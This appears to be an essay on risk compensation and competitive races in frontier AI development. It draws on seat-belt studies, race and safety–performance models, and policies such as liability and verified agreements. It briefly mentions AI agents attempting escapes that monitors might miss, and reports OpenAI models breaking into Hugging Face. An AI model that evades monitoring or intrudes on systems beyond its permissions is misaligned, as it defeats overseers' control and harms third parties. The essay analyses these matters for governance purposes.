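The extra year or two that Dario Amodei argued for in September would be much longer than these pauses. If the failure rate fell fourfold each year, it would be 4 to 16 times lower by the end of the delay. Researchers would also have time for problems that no company can solve in 11 days. But in cybersecurity the delay may come too late, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical by its own definition. The case for delay is stronger in biology and in AI self-improvement, where defenders need more time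 or have less experience.

If one company slowed down alone, its competitors would catch up, so Amodei wants all frontier developers to slow down. Without mandatory rules of the kind Jakub Pachocki wants, each developer decides for itself when safety is lagging and when it has caught up.

Before it pauses, a developer could make that decision easier to check by publishing its conditions for resuming. For example, it could promise to keep training stopped until outside evaluators were 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 escape attempts would succeed unnoticed. The evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts with no unnoticed escapes. OpenAI's agents could probably make that many attempts, but the evaluators would need their own way to detect escapes, because OpenAI's monitors would be part of what they were testing.

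## Do developers use better safety to take more risk?

In 1815 the chemist Humphry Davy designed a lamp for coal mines, where a candle could ignite the gas. He enclosed the flame in fine wire gauze, which absorbed enough heat to stop the fire spreading to the gas outside. Mine owners then opened seams that had been too dangerous to work. A parliamentary committee reported in 1835 that more miners had died in the coalfields of north-east England in the 18 years after the lamp arrived than in the 18 years before. The mines were also growing, so each hour of work may still have become safer.

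Economists use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risk because a protective measure has made each unit of activity safer. An AI developer could do the same. If safety researchers cut an agent's failure rate to a quarter, and customers respond by giving it six times as much work, expected harm rises by half.

### Evidence from cars

American regulators began requiring seat belts and other protective equipment in new cars in the 1960s. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths because drivers had responded by driving more dangerously, an offset he called "virtually complete". According to doc.surf's *Risk compensation*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, a reanalysis of his data found numerous errors, and his model failed to predict death rates even for the years before the rules.

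Later evidence on seat belts also counts against a full offset. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, Cohen and Einav (2003) compared belt use and deaths across the United States. They found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. A 2023 replication, recorded by FORRT under the same title, linked stricter belt laws to 5–9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

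*Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) explains why the question is hard to settle. Crash tests suggested that seat belts cut the risk of a fatal accident by 45%, but those tests don't measure whether people drive faster when they wear a belt. Police reports cover only drivers who crashed, so researchers who rely on them miss the drivers who avoided a crash because of a safety device. Maheshri and Winston also cite their own 2006 finding, with Fred Mannering, that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes. A large offset is therefore possible, even if seat belts didn't produce one.

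The offset should be largest where extra speed brings the greatest benefit. Reckless driving saves a commuter a few minutes, but it may win a racing driver the race. Studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, have found especially strong evidence of risk compensation. AI developers are more like racing drivers than commuters, since they can gain a great deal by being first.

### A race between two teams

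Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

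Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, a team regards losing as just as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose the same *s*, each has a 50% chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny ε raises its chance of winning by ε, and a win is worth *s*, so it gains *s* × ε. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. A team therefore gains by cutting safety whenever *s* is above 1/2. Both teams end up at *s* = 1/2, where the chance of disaster is 50%. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have had a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

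When *n* teams have no information, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. If *µ* equals *e*, five such teams would each choose 0.2, which makes the chance of disaster 80%.

Information changes the odds too. When both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes just enough risk to stop the other team from trying to overtake it, and its safety level is its lead divided by *e*. If the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5 and *e* is 1, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the chances of disaster for two teams with *µ* = 1 are:

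| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity helps in every row. One way to reduce it is a windfall clause, in which a company promises to share extraordinary profits from AI. A team that expects a share of the winner's profits has less to fear from losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such clauses using the same race model.

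Reducing how much precautions slow a team always helps in this model. If safety researchers halve the slowdown, a team's score becomes *c* − *s*/2, which has the same effect as doubling *µ*. Two uninformed teams with an enmity of 1 then choose total safety. They have no reason to respond by taking more risk, because a working AI is worth 1 however powerful it is, whereas real developers can use the gain to build a more powerful AI.

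Experiments with people also suggest that a developer's position in the race matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choosing between safe and unsafe development respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the race. Falling behind led people to choose unsafe development. Companies have reputations and customers to protect, so they may behave better than players in a game, but they also have far more money at stake.

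### When developers spend the gain on performance

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe and three colleagues built a model in which developers can choose a stronger AI system as well as a faster route to it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces the model with the puzzle of why a safety breakthrough might not reduce risk. In the example, safety researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company learns of it. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before.

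The safety–performance tradeoff model starts from the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. Safety researchers often try to improve this tradeoff. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for example, recommends improving the performance of safe designs so that developers give up less by choosing them. But a developer can then use the gain to make the same system safer, build a stronger system at the old level of risk, or do some of each.

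A simplified version with one developer shows when each happens. Let the developer choose a performance *p*, which is also what it earns if nothing goes wrong. The chance of disaster is *p*/*k*, and safety research raises *k*. The developer's expected earnings are:

*p* × (1 − *p*/*k*)

These are highest at *p* = *k*/2, where the chance of disaster is 1/2 for any *k*. Doubling *k* halves the risk of any given system, but the developer responds by doubling performance, which brings the risk back to 1/2.

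This can't continue forever, because at any given time there is a level of performance that the developer can't afford to exceed. Trager and his colleagues call this the performance boundary. If the boundary is 100 in the example, the developer reaches it when *k* is 200, and after that further safety research lowers the risk.

A developer may also have something to lose in a disaster, such as an existing business worth *v*. It then chooses *p* = (*k* − *v*)/2, unless the boundary stops it first:

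| *k* | Chance of disaster with nothing else to lose | Chance of disaster with 40 to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 25% |
| 160 | 50% | 38% |
| 240 | 42% | 42% |
| 400 | 25% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

In the last column, safety research first raises the risk and then lowers it. Aviation followed a similar path. The earliest aeroplanes caused few deaths because few people were willing to fly in them. Better aeroplanes attracted more passengers, which led to more crashes, until flying became so safe that further improvements easily outweighed the growth in traffic.

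Cheaper safety therefore lowers risk in the example once *k* exceeds 2 × the boundary + *v*. Competition makes the developer reach the boundary at a lower *k*. If the developer has nothing else to lose and its chance of beating a rival also rises in proportion to performance, it maximises *p*² × (1 − *p*/*k*). It chooses *p* = 2*k*/3, which carries a 67% chance of disaster, and reaches the boundary when *k* is 150. Modeling Cooperation concludes that safety improvements may help most when companies don't care much about safety, because such companies are already building the strongest systems they can.

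Modeling Cooperation considers it possible but highly unlikely that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In the trade-off model, this happens only if the improvement helps at every level of performance, as in the example, and a particular rule determines who wins. Safety researchers can make this even less likely by focusing on systems that a company is about to deploy anyway. If a method makes those systems safer but doesn't make a much stronger one safe enough to sell, the company has little opportunity to compensate by taking more risk.

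The boundary can also move. If *k* is 400 and the developer has nothing else to lose, the risk is 25% when the boundary is 100. If better chips and training methods raise the boundary to 200, the risk returns to 50%. Trager and his colleagues left out the possibility that a safety improvement helps move the boundary, as a method like reinforcement learning from human feedback could.

Companies that already release the strongest system they can build can't respond to better safety by releasing a stronger one. But by late 2026, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training over safety concerns, so those concerns limited it at least some of the time. Better safety research would have let it release that model sooner. This was partly the purpose of the research, but it also means that risk compensation is probably a bigger concern now than when developers released nearly everything they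 built.

### Would a richer society choose more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) are more optimistic about compensation in *Existential Risk and Growth*, because they consider a whole society instead of a company. In their model, technology sets the maximum that people could consume, *A*. People consume a share *x* of this and give up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe is a constant times *A*^α × *x*^β, where α measures how quickly technology adds danger and β how quickly sacrifices reduce it.

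Civilisation has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if two conditions hold. First, β must be greater than α, so that a society could reduce the risk by holding its consumption steady and spending all its growth on safety. Second, people must want to do something like this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe people's preferences with a number γ, which must be greater than 1. This means that when consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls by more than half. At γ = 1.5, it falls by 65%.

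If both conditions hold, the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero, though it may rise at first, while people are poor enough to want consumption more than safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution. If γ is 1, the risk falls too slowly to make indefinite survival possible, and if γ is less than 1, it settles above zero. The model also requires β to be greater than 1, so that each further sacrifice for safety achieves less.

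In their illustration, the risk is 0.1% a year today, rises for about another 25 years and then declines, leaving civilisation with a 65% chance of surviving. A sudden ten-year jump in technology raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, because people spend less time in the dangerous period. But with the numbers they chose, the yearly risk eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so halving it would take more than 170 years. That slow decline offers little reassurance about AI models, which companies replace every few months.

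The bigger problem is that this model has a single planner who makes all the decisions. Carl Shulman, who helped develop the race model, raised this objection to an earlier version in the forum thread *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that fear of falling behind a rival can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich people become. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the expected rise in safety spending. An AI company in a race resembles the planner even less than a government does, because it collects much of the profit from a stronger AI model but bears only a small part of the loss if civilisation ends.

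Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can raise risk if policy fails badly enough or if the speed itself is dangerous. The 2025 version of their paper *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. That is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't establish that AI companies are moving slower than the safest speed.

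### Does unregulated safety research help careless developers?

Some advocates of AI regulation think that without regulation, safety research can do harm even if no developer responds to better safety by taking more risk. They argue that careful companies will adopt the new precautions and slow down, while careless companies will ignore them and take the lead.

The first premise is that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, so a small lead grows. This is plausible because better models attract investment and can help with research. But leads have often been short so far. For example, Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was about a month. The premise may become more accurate as AI systems do more of the research.

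The second is that careful companies develop more slowly. Extra tests and pauses do take time. A company that loses 10% of its speed to them will be about two and a half months behind after two years. But some safety methods also make a product better, and a careful company that adopts them first may gain customers.

The third premise, that careless companies are more dangerous, is true if their models are as capable as those of careful companies. But a careful company with a very strong model might be more dangerous than a careless one with a weak model. OpenAI had safety teams and a detailed rulebook when its models broke into Hugging Face.

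The fourth is that, without regulation, careful companies adopt more precautions than careless ones. Whether this holds depends on the precaution. Developers widely adopted reinforcement learning from human feedback without any law requiring it, because people prefer assistants that follow instructions. A test that delays every launch by a month is much less attractive to a careless company.

So the argument applies to research whose main result is that developers need another expensive precaution, but not to research that makes a known precaution cheaper. Making a precaution cheaper reduces the careful company's disadvantage and gives the careless one less reason to refuse it. The second kind of research usually depends on the first, because somebody has to show that a precaution is necessary before anyone works on making it cheaper. Evidence that careful companies use to justify slowing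 down can also help persuade a government to regulate the others.

### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

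Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This resembles the argument about careless developers, but Anthropic used it to justify relaxing its own commitment.

The new condition also resembles the race model, in which a leader that knows its rival's capability can be only as careful as its lead allows. Armstrong and his co-authors derived this for teams that care only about the outcome of the race. It is worrying that a company founded largely out of concern for safety arrived at a similar rule.

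The change is evidence of competitive pressure, which makes risk compensation more likely. It isn't itself an example of risk compensation, because Anthropic didn't say that better safeguards had made pausing unnecessary. OpenAI paused twice in 2026 without a large lead, though only for days or weeks, so the change doesn't show that companies never pause without one.

Anthropic's reasons are hard to separate from its interests, because a company that mainly wanted revenue could also say that pausing alone would be useless. A company that sincerely believed this should at least welcome a slowdown that also binds its rivals, and Dario Amodei's call in September 2026 for all frontier developers to slow down is consistent with that. Accepting an enforceable rule that cost Anthropic money would be better evidence of sincerity.

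### What would change the result?

Binding rules can stop developers from using a safety gain to increase performance. In the one-developer example, suppose a regulator had capped performance at 40 before safety research doubled *k* from 80 to 160. The chance of disaster would have fallen from 50% to 25%, instead of staying the same. The regulator could also limit the risk itself to, say, 10%, which would let developers build stronger systems as safety improved. A limit on risk would give them more reason to pay for safety research than a limit on performance, but a regulator would find risk much harder to measure.

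A tax on computing power is a less direct way to restrain performance. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), higher input costs can improve safety if developers respond by cutting performance more than safety, but the tax does harm if they mainly cut safety.

Liability makes a developer pay for the damage it does to other people. A fixed bill of 40 has the same effect as an existing business worth 40. It lowers the risk, but the developer still takes more risk as safety improves, until the developer reaches the boundary. A bill that grows with performance works better. If the bill always equals *p*, the developer chooses *p* = *k*/4, and the risk stays at 25% instead of 50% until the developer reaches the boundary. In practice, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability deters the largest disasters least. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer has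 a reason to check the safeguards beforehand.

Companies can also share safety methods, so that careful companies don't have to pay for research that their competitors skip. But sharing alone isn't enough, since every company in Modeling Cooperation's puzzle knows about the breakthrough. Sharing can even increase the risk if the method also helps a weaker company catch up. When two teams with an enmity of 1 know each other's capabilities, narrowing the leader's advantage from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the chance of disaster from 70% to 90%. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* reaches a similar conclusion about subsidies that narrow the gap between developers' capabilities when safety greatly reduces performance. Methods that improve safety without adding capability are therefore the best to share.

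Verified agreements could let developers choose more safety without losing the race. In the first two-team example, each team has an expected value of 0.5 if both choose total safety, compared with 0.25 when they race. But if one team keeps the agreement, the other can raise its expected value to about 0.54 by secretly cutting its safety to about 0.82. The gain is only about 0.04, so a penalty of 0.2 would deter cheating if inspectors caught it a little more than 22% of the time.

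Verification is also a reason to want more openness, even though information makes the original race more dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a recent model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that teams couldn't make agreements, so knowing about a rival only helped them compete. If teams can make agreements, each needs to know enough about the other to tell whether it is cheating. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside auditors, but a company that breaks it risks little more than its reputation.
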